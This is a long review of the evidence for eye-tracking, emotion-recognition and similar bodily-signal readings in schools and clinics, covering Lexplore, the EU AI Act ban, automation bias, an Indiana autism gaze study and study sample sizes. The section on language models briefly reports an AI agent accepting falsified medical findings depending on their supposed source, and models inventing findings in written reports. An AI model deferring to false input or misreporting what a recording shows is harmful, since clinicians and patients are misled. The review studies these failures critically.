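Mattias Nilsson Benfatto and Gustaf Öqvist Seimyr, who co-wrote the 2016 study, founded Lexplore in 2017. Its product records a pupil's eyes while the pupil reads short passages on a screen. Software then compares the pupil with others of the same age and sex and assigns one of five levels of reading attainment, according to *Preventive Digital Mental Health for Children in Primary Schools*. Lexplore says it has served 800 schools and completed more than a million assessments.

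The company's own accuracy figures are hard to interpret. According to Lexplore's *The research behind the award winning assessment*, the method was 86% accurate in a study of 3,444 Swedish pupils that began in 2015. That is almost ten points lower than in the 2016 paper, probably in part because ordinary classes include the middling readers whom the older recordings left out. Lexplore reports 97% accuracy across grades 1 to 8 for its current models, which use data from American schools. The summary does not define a correct result or name the reference standard, so a school cannot tell what the 97% measures.

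Lexplore also reports a test-retest reliability of 85%. If this is a correlation of 0.85, a pupil who scores at the 16th percentile could have a true score anywhere from about the 4th to the 41st. A pupil at the 4th percentile needs urgent help, while one at the 41st is close to average, so a teacher should treat a single result as a reason to look further.

There is little independent evidence. *Identifying reading disabilities through eye movements* (2026), a study of Lexplore by researchers at two American universities, reports significant differences in fixation patterns between elementary pupils with and without reading disabilities. This supports the idea behind the product, but groups can differ clearly on average even when many individuals overlap (section 3). Outside researchers may also be unable to check how the software reaches its result. *Speech connectedness predicts reading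 performance three months in advance* used Lexplore to measure children's reading, but its researchers received only the automated results, without the raw eye data.

Lexplore also publishes results from schools that use the product. In one Swedish group of 32 schools, the share of pupils at or above the expected level rose from 51% to 70% over four school years. In a municipality with 12 schools, it rose from 73% to 78%. The company notes that these are yearly snapshots that do not follow the same pupils. There were also no comparison schools, and the measurements came from the product, so the rise may reflect different pupils, better teaching, or familiarity with the test.

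A newer version runs in a web browser with a standard webcam, according to Lexplore's *Add research-based reading assessment to your product*. Webcam gaze estimates are often wrong by several centimetres (section 2), which is more than the width of most words on a screen. Some averages may still be repeatable. Dutta and colleagues describe a Korean study in which 200 children read twice from a tablet with a front camera. The ICC was 0.82 for average fixation length and 0.76 for reading speed. Repeatable averages do not show that the software picks out the right pupils, and the two large Swedish datasets came from infrared trackers. A school that wants the webcam version should ask for accuracy figures from webcams.

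### What does eye tracking add to a short reading test?

The best evidence on this comes from the Swedish school study by Strandberg and colleagues, two of whom own shares in a company that sells reading assessments. First-, second- and third-graders read two short texts in front of an eye tracker at their own schools, and the researchers analysed 2,679 recordings. The pupils also took some quick tests. In one, they read aloud as many words as they could in 30 seconds, and in another they did the same with invented words, which shows whether a child can sound out unfamiliar spellings.

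The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in scores on each test could be explained by three gaze measures: average fixation length, length of forward saccades, and share of regressions.

| Test | Variation explained by gaze |
|---|---|
| Reading real words aloud | 56% |
| Reading speed in the texts | 55% |
| Reading invented words aloud | 45% |
| Marking the breaks between words printed without spaces | 32% |
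| Naming letters quickly | 25–29% |
| Spotting repeated letters in a string | 2.7% |

Gaze predicts scores on the reading tests best and hardly predicts scores on a letter-spotting test, which makes sense. Explaining 56% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, which is strong, but the eye tracker is still an indirect and noisier way of measuring what the 30-second test measures directly. Regressions, the best-known sign of a struggling reader, had mostly weak correlations with the test results. A smaller Danish study by Klerke and Engmose (2024), *Måling af flydende læsning med øjenbevægelser i skolen*, also reports that eye tracking during independent reading can measure differences in fourth-graders' reading and spelling.

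Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues make the best case for eye tracking. Existing tests require the child to speak, write or mark words, often against the clock, and an adult has to score the answers. A gaze recording needs none of this, and the child may feel less like they are performing. The researchers estimate that tests in second and third grade are typically 80–90% accurate, with a good balance of sensitivity and specificity only when a school combines several of them. They also mention two tests for younger children that each caught only about 42% of those who later developed dyslexia. Eye tracking during reading cannot help these younger children, who have not yet learned to read.

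Saving teachers time may matter more than any gain in accuracy. After five minutes of reading, Lexplore reports the number of words a pupil read correctly per minute, a score and a percentile. A teacher can count the words using a printed passage and a stopwatch, then look up the percentile in a table of norms, but doing this for 200 pupils takes days. Automatic scoring is useful there even if the eye movements add nothing to the result.

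Researchers could check whether eye movements add anything by giving a whole year group both the gaze test and a short word-reading test, then assessing every pupil's reading two years later. The eye tracker would be worth using if the two tests together predicted later difficulties better than the short test alone. Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues compared their model only with published results from other tests given to different children.

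### Attention and mental effort

Training a model to detect attention requires examples labelled with whether the learner was paying attention. Researchers often get these labels by interrupting people and asking what they were thinking about. These self-reports can be wrong, as can self-reports of stress (section 3).

Jaiyeola, Wong and colleagues, in *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence*, interrupted readers seven times in this way, but the model they report instead predicts whether a reader has a condition such as ADHD, autism, dyslexia or an anxiety disorder. The 354 adults they recruited, whose average age was 37, read a 40-paragraph text at home while WebGazer, the webcam program from section 2, estimated their gaze. About half had described themselves as neurodivergent.

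The model's AUC was 0.60, and ranged from 0.53 to 0.61 for particular conditions, so it was at best slightly better than guessing, which would score 0.5. The researchers' measure of agreement (a kappa of 0.14) implies that about 57% of its answers were right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They say that 15–20% of the population is neurodivergent. If the model were equally good at recognising neurodivergent and neurotypical people, only about a fifth to a quarter of the people it flagged would be neurodivergent. The researchers state that nobody should use the findings to diagnose people or single them out.

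The study also shows that cleaning the data can remove the signs of inattention a teacher is looking for. The researchers discarded paragraphs that a reader had finished in under a second or that had too few gaze measurements, then those with missing values, removing 30% of the paragraphs in all. Some of these losses had technical causes, but a reader who skips a paragraph or looks away from the screen may be the clearest case of inattention in the data.

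*A Critical Review of Recent Advances in Deep Learning and Machine Learning* (2026) covers about two dozen studies that used eye tracking and machine learning to classify mental load. In many experiments on mental effort, people do an easy and a hard version of the same task, such as remembering a shorter or longer run of letters, and the researchers label the hard version "high load". A model trained this way learns to recognise which version of the task someone is doing, and that may not match how much effort they are making. In a classroom, a pupil who has given up on a hard exercise, or has already mastered it, may be making little or no effort.

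According to the same review, most of the experiments took place under controlled conditions with few participants, and it is unclear how well the models transfer to other people and other kinds of learning. The review included only healthy people without cognitive impairments, so it provides no evidence about pupils with ADHD or learning disabilities, who might gain most from such software. It appeared in June 2026 but covers studies published before 2023, and newer models may do better.

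Newer software can make weak evidence sound more convincing. The reading assistant described in section 1, for example, reports moments when the reader's gaze leaves the text. A pupil who looks away may be daydreaming or working out what the sentence means, and the gaze record looks the same in both cases. If a teacher has time to ask the pupil a question about the paragraph, the answer is better evidence than the gaze record.

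### Can software read feelings from faces?

Vendors have offered emotion recognition to schools as a way to monitor engagement. The EU's AI Act expresses doubts about the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express one emotion in different ways at different times. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings of these systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) quote these reasons and cite *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues of research on facial movements.

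The lack of specificity is the hardest problem to fix because it lies in faces, not software (see reverse inference, section 3). Pupils frown when they are confused, but also when they are concentrating or squinting at the board. Suppose pupils frown 60% of the time when confused and 20% of the time when concentrating, and are concentrating nine times as often as they are confused. Only a quarter of the frowns would then come from confused pupils, even if the camera detected frowns perfectly.

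A fair argument for the software is that teachers also guess from faces, and a teacher with 30 pupils will miss some who are quietly upset. Researchers could test this by comparing the guesses of teachers and software with what the pupils say they felt. But the software would have to do better than a teacher who can also ask a pupil who seems upset, and who usually knows what happened at break.

Developers can train the software on faces from many cultures and combine faces with voice, posture and what is happening in the lesson. This should reduce some errors, especially those that affect particular groups, but the training data still needs correct labels. If observers label the training videos, the software learns to reproduce their judgments, including their mistakes.

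The strongest argument for emotion-reading software applies when the reading helps the person who receives it. For example, software that suggests what a classmate's expression might mean could help an autistic pupil who finds expressions hard to interpret. The pupil can ignore a bad suggestion, and nobody's grade or record depends on it. The Commission accepts that emotion recognition can have benefits of this kind in medical care. The argument does not support software that reports a pupil's feelings to the school.

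### The EU ban

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to suppliers as well as schools, and covers pupils, students and applicants of any age, online or in person.

The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces because of the imbalance of power there, as well as the scientific objections. Pupils are in a weak position to refuse, and a wrong reading could affect how the school treats them. The scientific objections apply just as much to shops, where the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, with extra duties (section 9). Consistent with this, the Commission says that a person may privately use a language-learning app with emotion recognition, but a school may not require students to use it.

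The ban covers only inferences from *biometric data*, which the Commission interprets broadly enough to include eye movements, heartbeats, brain waves and typing rhythm as well as faces and voices. Software that judges the mood of a pupil's essay from its words is therefore outside the ban. The guidelines give these examples from education:

| Use | Prohibited? |
|---|---|
| Inferring students' interest and attention with emotion recognition | Yes |
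| Tracking eyes in an online exam to detect unauthorised material | No, if the system infers no emotions |
| Detecting that students are talking to each other during an online lecture | No, on the same condition |
| Using emotion recognition in admission tests | Yes |
| Using it in role-play to train actors or teachers | No, if the results cannot affect grades or certificates |
| Assessing students' well-being, motivation or satisfaction | Yes |
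| Assisting students with autism, or improving access for blind or deaf students | No, under the medical exception |

The online exam is legal under this ban only because the software reports nothing beyond where the student is looking. If it also reported that the student seemed anxious, it would be prohibited. Legal gaze tracking is not necessarily accurate, since a student who looks away to think can look like one who is reading hidden notes.

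The Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means use of a medical device with the CE mark, which signals conformity with EU rules. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. To use the exception, a school must have an explicit need, check that no less intrusive method would work, limit the use in time and scale, and use the data for nothing else. Software to detect depression or burnout in a school does not qualify. The ban does not cover a doctor who uses emotion recognition while examining a patient, so a tool that is legal in a clinic may be illegal in a school.

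### What remains unclear

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. For teachers, the most important open question is what counts as an emotion. The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, while the Commission treats inferring interest and attention as prohibited. Drooping eyelids can mean that a pupil is tired or bored, so a product's legality could depend on which word it shows the teacher. None of the Commission's school examples deals with mental effort.

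A dyslexia screener seems clearly outside the ban, because reading level is not an emotion. A computerised attention test that a psychologist gives at school is a less clear case. Measuring performance on a task is different from watching a class for signs of boredom, but the Commission does not make that distinction in its wording about attention.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, identifies further gaps:

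- The ban does not mention intentions, such as planning to drop out of school, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition does. The Commission reads intentions into the ban, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees.
- Neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion.
- It is uncertain how the ban treats products in which emotion recognition is a secondary function. The Commission's exam example settles the case in which a school uses that function, but not clearly the case in which a school buys the product and leaves it switched off.
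- The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law, which requires that the data can identify a person. If courts adopted the narrower definition, many emotion-reading systems would escape the ban.

The Commission puts systems that measure the general noise and mood of a crowd outside the ban, because they do not infer the emotions of a particular person. That reason does not apply to software that calculates a "class engagement" score by reading each pupil's face and averaging the results, because it infers each pupil's emotions first. A vendor could still argue that the score is exempt because it describes the whole class.

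Data protection law applies in any case, and regulators used it against emotion recognition before the ban existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the rules by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to their employer.

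## Do professionals decide better with the reading in front of them?

Even where the law allows a psychologist, doctor or teacher to use a reading, it may not improve their decisions. The reading may repeat what they already know, correct a mistake, or lead them away from a right answer. Sensitivity and specificity cannot show how often each happens, because they measure the software's accuracy on its own.

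Suppose a clinician and a gaze test are each right about 80 of 100 children. If they are wrong about the same 20, the test adds nothing. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right about 64 children, both wrong about 4, and disagree about 32, with each right about half of those. A clinician who always followed or always ignored the test would still be right about 80 children. The test helps only if the clinician can tell which is right when they disagree, or if disagreement leads to a longer assessment. Sending the 32 to a specialist would leave only 4 mistakes among the other 68.

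### Measuring what a reading adds

*Incremental validity* is the accuracy a test adds to the information the professional already has. A test that is 90% accurate adds no accuracy if an interview with the parents already picks out the same children. *Evidence‐based use of scalable biomarkers to increase diagnostic efficiency* predicts that a gaze measure will add something after ordinary autism screening because it picks up different processes. That prediction is reasonable but needs testing.

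The direct test is to have professionals judge the same cases with and without the reading, and compare both sets of judgements with a reference standard that does not depend on the reading. The order of the two rounds should be random, with enough time between them to forget the cases. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* did this with software that reads heart ultrasound. The cardiologists' average AUC was 0.865 alone and 0.883 with the software. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from just below zero to 0.037, so the software may have added nothing. Two of the five cardiologists improved significantly, and accuracy generally rose the more often a cardiologist accepted the software's advice.

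A simpler design records the professional's opinion and the reading separately, then combines them by a formula. This can show that the reading adds information to the opinion, but not how professionals respond to the reading. Snyder's study of the theta/beta ratio (section 3) and an eye-tracking study in Indiana used this design.

### The Indiana study

Keehn, Monahan and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Biomarkers and Autism Diagnosis in Primary Care*, worked with seven primary-care practices whose clinicians had trained to assess young children for autism. A clinician examined each child, made a diagnosis and rated their own certainty. Within 16 weeks, the researchers visited to record the child's eyes, and a psychologist made a specialist diagnosis using the ADOS-2, other standard tests and an interview with the caregiver. The psychologist's diagnosis was autism for 102 of the 146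 children with usable recordings. Thirty of the other 44 had a general developmental delay or a language disorder, which made the comparison harder than in the many gaze studies that use healthy volunteers.

Six measures from the recordings were related to autism, including how long a child looked at nonsocial videos, how often the child failed to shift gaze to a new object, and how the pupils responded to light. For each measure, the researchers chose a cut-off that 95% of the children without autism did not exceed. A child who exceeded any one of the six cut-offs tested positive. Each child without autism therefore had six chances of a false positive, which would produce a false-positive rate of 26% if the measures were independent. The actual rate was 23% (10 of 44). The gaze test had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 77%.

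The researchers then used a program that repeatedly splits a group by whichever piece of information best separates autistic children from the others. It produced the rule below, in which "sure" means the clinician was highly or completely certain.

| Gaze test | Clinician's diagnosis | Further condition | Decision under the rule | Children who had autism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Autism | None | Autism | 57 of 57 |
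| Positive | Not autism | Two or more measures positive | Autism | 10 of 10 |
| Positive | Not autism | One measure positive, clinician unsure | Autism | 9 of 10 |
| Positive | Not autism | One measure positive, clinician sure | Refer for more assessment | 3 of 12 |
| Negative | Autism | Clinician sure | Autism | 12 of 15 |
| Negative | Autism | Clinician unsure | Refer for more assessment | 2 of 7 |
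| Negative | Not autism | None | Not autism | 9 of 35 |

The rule's published sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 87%, but these figures cover only the 127 children for whom it gives a decision. The next table includes all 146.

| | Clinician alone | Gaze test alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children identified (of 102) | 71 | 79 | 88 |
| Autistic children missed | 31 | 23 | 9 |
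| Other children correctly cleared (of 44) | 36 | 34 | 26 |
| Other children wrongly diagnosed | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Children referred for more assessment | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The rule clears fewer children without autism than the clinicians did, because it refers 14 of them. But it makes 13 mistakes, compared with the clinicians' 39, partly because it can refer children instead of deciding. Even if it had to decide about all 146 children and called the 19 it referred non-autistic, it would still be right about 128 (88%), while the clinicians were right about 107 (73%).

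The gain is possible because the clinicians and the gaze test made mostly different mistakes. Both missed nine of the same autistic children, close to the seven expected if their mistakes were unrelated, and they never wrongly diagnosed the same child with autism. In the researchers' statistical models, which accounted for the clinician's diagnosis and certainty, the gaze test still helped to predict the specialist's diagnosis.

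The real gain is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the six measures, set the cut-offs and built the rule using the same 146 children. Only 44 of the children did not have autism, so each cut-off depended on the two or so of them with the most extreme results. The researchers also rebuilt the rule five times, each time using part of the data and testing it on the rest. This gave an average AUC of 0.90 for the chosen version, but only three of the five rounds produced that version. As the paper describes it, the measures and cut-offs were already fixed by then, so this check did not test them.

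The clinicians may also have been less accurate than usual in this study. In *Purdue researcher focuses on early detection for, strengths within individuals with autism*, Brouk puts the accuracy of the Indiana network's diagnoses at about 80%, which would leave the gaze test fewer errors to correct. Missing data are another weakness. Depending on the task, between 50% and 94% of children gave usable data, and the researchers counted a missing measure as normal, so a restless child had fewer chances to test positive.

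This study cannot show whether clinicians would use a gaze result well, because its clinicians never saw one. A clinician who dropped an autism diagnosis whenever the gaze test was negative would have been wrong about 14 of 22 children.

The team does not appear to have published a test of the rule on new children. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that it planned a large replication, followed by a clinical trial in real appointments. Riley Children's Foundation's *Innovation that Strengthens Access and Accuracy at Early Autism Evaluation Hubs*, updated in April 2026, describes a 15-minute eye-tracking session and software that combines the result with the clinician's findings, but gives no new accuracy figures.

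Indiana University is also running a study of 100 children, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Use of Eye Tracking to Aid in Autism Risk Detection*. It began in January 2025 and should finish in April 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Use of Eye Tracking to Aid in Autism Risk Detection*. The study records the children's eye movements after their evaluation is complete and has no comparison group, so it can test the gaze measures again but not whether clinicians decide better with them.

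### What happens when the software is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite one's own evidence to the contrary. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no warning. A psychologist who accepts a false "likely ADHD" makes the first error, and a teacher who stops worrying about a struggling reader because the dyslexia screener found nothing makes the second. The review's experimental evidence comes from medicine, so it applies to psychologists only by analogy.

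The closest experiment to this report's subject used software that reads case notes rather than bodily signals. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without. They were right in 24 of 42 decisions with it (57%) and 28 of 42 without it (67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

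The software's suggestion was wrong in ten of these decisions. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. The researchers conclude that such software can help inexperienced clinicians, because trainees did well when it was right. But trainees were right in 11 of 20 decisions with the software and 13 of 20 without it, so the study gives no sign of an overall benefit, though it included too few decisions to rule one out.

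*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer effect from a much larger experiment. In it, 259 American hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. Software estimated the likelihood of each cause from X-rays, laboratory results and vital signs. For causes that the software tended to get wrong, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong answer. They always did the cases without software first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

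The researchers also tried hiding the answers most likely to be wrong and showing some clinicians the message "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians' accuracy was 55%, and they gave unnecessary treatments no more often than clinicians working alone. But they left out a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% for clinicians working alone. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although everyone in this group had confirmed that it did not mean this. Gaze tests could have the same problem. EarliPoint gives some children a borderline result and others no result (section 4), and a clinician might treat either as weak evidence against autism.

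Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions came from simulated software. The first ten were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

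Tutors showed a similar pattern in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared them with people recruited online. When a wrong suggestion appeared as a label alone, tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. People who saw no suggestion were wrong significantly less often. This is the closest evidence on teachers, but the decisions were about tutoring, not a pupil's gaze or attention.

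Professionals may still benefit from seeing an imperfect reading. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays gave an answer before and after seeing the software's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would help on average if the software was right more than about a quarter of the time. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the software was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to help them. Answering first may have protected participants from wrong feedback, but the experiment did not test this separately.

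People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate, whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. A false reading may therefore do no more harm than a colleague's false opinion. But a clinician can ask a colleague for reasons and can reread the case notes that Leroy's software analysed, whereas a psychologist who sees only a gaze score cannot tell which looks produced it.

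The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The only evidence on how professionals treat automatic readings of a bodily signal in daily practice comes from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 of them. Doctors changed the automatic reading in about 30% of cases. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with over 36 years changed 28%.

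We can't tell from these figures how often the doctors were right to accept or change a reading. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports that about 39% of automatic readings were wrong in a separate group of 526 patients. If the error rate were similar in both groups, the doctors would have let some mistakes through, but the software and the patients may have differed.

The AQUA trial of QbTest (section 5) compared whole groups of children, so it does not show what clinicians did when a report was wrong.

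### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

In recent experiments, AI explanations have mostly made people more confident without making them more accurate, even though an explanation should make mistakes easier to spot. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy, at about 49%, did not improve. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer, whether or not their confidence was justified.

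*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports the same pattern among 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, who used a tool designed to let them check its reasoning. Their confidence rose significantly, but their accuracy did not. Senior clinicians did more of the checking. In the autism experiment by Leroy and colleagues, the software underlined the sentences behind its suggestion, and clinicians were as confident when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right. Written reasoning did not protect the tutors in *AI Knows Best?* either.

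A user's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a reading helps. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, a 2026 pilot of Canvas Dx, surveyed the clinicians who had used it. All four who replied were confident in its diagnoses, but their confidence does not show whether they diagnosed more accurately with it. Contemporary Pediatrics notes that researchers still need to study how well eye-tracking tests for autism perform in community and primary care.

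Explanations of bodily signals can also be wrong. Some software highlights parts of a heart recording to show what most influenced its answer. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) discusses a test of 12 such methods, in which Arends and colleagues compared more than 1.5 million highlighted maps. They found that the methods had limited reliability and advised caution in high-stakes settings. A highlighted stretch of a brain-wave recording could likewise look like the reason for the software's answer when it wasn't.

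There is better evidence for showing confidence scores, but only if they are accurate. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Showing the AI's past performance made people rely on it more, even when it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reported a breast cancer experiment with 28 health professionals in which high confidence scores increased trust so much that accuracy fell. Low scores made people slower and more cautious.

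These results fit together if people take the scores at face value. A score helps when it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers shown with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is difficult with small training sets, because a child's estimated probability can change a lot just because the model was trained on different children (section 6), and a clinician who saw only one number would have no reason to doubt it.

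Plain warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples for invented diseases with help from a biased AI. Warning them that it could make mistakes reduced how much they adopted its bias. The task was entirely fictitious, so participants had no knowledge of their own to use, and professionals may react differently.

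### When a language model writes the interpretation

A general-purpose language model can turn a recording into paragraphs that read like a colleague's report. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language will increase automation bias, but it identified no studies that tested this directly. The review of AI use by psychologists describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model followed it when it was wrong. That trial concerned diagnostic reasoning, so it applies to reports on gaze or brain waves only by analogy.

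An overall score, like those in BrainBench (section 1), may not show how often such reports are free of mistakes. Suppose a report makes eight statements, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, only 66% of reports contain no error. The other third include at least one false statement, such as a pause the reader never made or a burst of slow waves that is not in the recording. A psychologist who spot-checks two of the eight statements would usually miss it.

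Consistency is easier to check. Conventional scoring software with fixed settings gives the same result every time for the same recording, while a language model may write a different report on each run. Running the model several times would expose some invented findings, since a finding that appears in only one of five reports is suspect. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a finding is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

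Language models may also repeat other software's errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a small pilot, tested an AI agent that had already stated its own view of a medical image and then received a false finding. The agent accepted the false finding more readily from some supposed sources than from others. Developers who have a language model write up the output of a separate gaze or EEG classifier should check whether the model ever challenges a wrong label.

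### Letting people correct the software

Professionals usually receive a finished reading and decide whether to believe it. The software can instead ask people for help earlier, when it is unsure of a measurement. Rasool (2026) tried this in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, using 100 home videos from a mobile game, 50 of autistic children and 50 of neurotypical children.

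The software labelled the emotion on the child's face in each of 1,000 video frames and gave each label a probability. When the probability fell below a threshold, or the software could not produce a label, vetted online workers labelled the frame instead. A classifier then used the labels to predict which children had autism. With the software's labels alone, its AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. When human labels replaced the least certain ones, the AUC rose to 0.76. At the highest threshold, 0.9, people labelled 597 of the frames. Sensitivity was 66% at that threshold and 51% at the lowest one, 0.1.

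People therefore did most of the labelling in the best version, and the result may mainly show that they read faces better than this software. Researchers would have to compare the mixture with a version in which people labelled every frame to find out whether the AI contributed anything. Performance also did not rise steadily as people labelled more frames, which suggests that chance played a part. With 50 children in each group, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.67 to 0.85.

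Rasool describes the study as a proof of concept that does not establish clinical validity or isolate the effect of the human labels. The videos were high quality, and the comparison group was neurotypical children rather than children with language delays or ADHD. Even at its best, the classifier missed about a third of the autistic children. The study offers evidence about how to build a better reading, but it does not show whether professionals would decide better with one, because no clinician used the classifier's output to make a decision.

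## What evidence should exist before a psychologist or teacher relies on a reading?

Each study in the earlier sections tests one part of the case for a reading, such as its stability or its agreement with a diagnosis. A psychologist or teacher needs evidence for all the parts, for the same product used in the same way on the same kind of person. The table lists eight stages of evidence in a sensible order, with the study each one needs.

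| Stage | Study |
|---|---|
| 1. Accurate measurement | People look at points in known positions, on the equipment and in the rooms where the test will take place. Some of them wear glasses or fidget. |
| 2. Repeatability | At least 50 people from the intended group take the test twice, days or weeks apart. The researchers publish the margin of error and the share of people whose label changed. |
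| 3. Construct validity | Researchers check that the score follows the trait it is meant to measure more closely than it follows age, sleep, language or another condition. |
| 4. Accuracy in the intended population | Everyone the test is meant for takes it, and an assessor who has not seen the reading makes the reference diagnosis. Failed recordings and borderline results stay in the count. |
| 5. External validation | A separate team repeats stage 4 at new sites, without changing the software or the cut-off. |
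| 6. Equal performance across groups | Stages 4 and 5 include enough affected people of each sex and language background to compare the groups. |
| 7. Effect on decisions and outcomes | Researchers randomly assign professionals or schools to see the reading or not, then compare their decisions and what happens to the people assessed. |
| 8. Monitoring | After release and after every update, the supplier rescores stored recordings and checks a random sample of new results against a reference assessment. |

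The early studies are cheap. Testing 50 people twice is enough to estimate an intraclass correlation near 0.80 to within about 0.10, and testing 200 narrows the margin to 0.05. A developer who skips this stage may pay for an accuracy study with thousands of participants and then find that the score changes from week to week.

The third stage is the most open to dispute. A reading that reliably picks out the right children would be useful even if nobody could explain it, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a reading that partly measures tiredness will fail in a clinic full of tired children who don't have the condition, and its developers won't expect it to. A good result in a randomised trial can therefore make up for weak evidence at stage 3, but only for people like those in the trial.

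### How many people does a study need?

To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Estimating a sensitivity near 80% with a margin of error of 5 points requires 246 people with the condition (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²). Only these people count towards sensitivity, so the total number researchers must test depends on the base rate.

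| Margin around 80% | People with the condition | People tested if 50% have it | People tested if 5% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 124 | 1,240 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 492 | 4,920 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 1,366 | 13,660 |

Few of the studies in earlier sections come close to this standard. The SenseToKnow study, one of the more realistic, included only 49 autistic children, so its sensitivity estimate is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

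When a condition is rare, a study needs many participants, so researchers like to recruit equal groups of people with and without it from specialist clinics. This gives a precise estimate, but for a different population from the one in which the reading will be used.

To save money, a study can give the reference assessment to everyone who tests positive and a random sample of the rest. Assessing only those who test positive would make sensitivity impossible to calculate, because nobody would know how many affected people tested negative. Suppose 4,920 pupils take a test that is 80% sensitive and 80% specific, and 5% of them have the condition. About 1,130 will test positive. Assessing those and a random quarter of the others takes about 2,080 assessments instead of 4,920. The margin of error for sensitivity widens from about ±5 points to about ±9, because each missed case in the sample represents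 four among all the pupils who tested negative.

Comparing groups requires even more people. A study needs about 290 affected children of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 80% in boys and 70% in girls.

Trials of outcomes must be larger still when they randomise schools instead of pupils. Suppose researchers randomly choose which schools see a screener's results, and a year later measure the reading of the pupils who started out weakest. To detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 390 such pupils in each group if the pupils' scores were independent. But pupils in one school share teachers, so their scores tend to be similar. With ten pupils per school, and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between schools, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 750 pupils, or 75 schools, in each group.

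Monitoring needs pooled data for a similar reason. A screener with 80% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 23% of pupils at a base rate of 5%. In a school of 200, that is 46 pupils. Chance alone moves that number by 12 either way, so the school would not notice if an update made the software slightly stricter. Across 50 such schools, the share would normally stay within one percentage point of 23%, and the supplier could spot the change within one round of testing.

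### What the American device rules require

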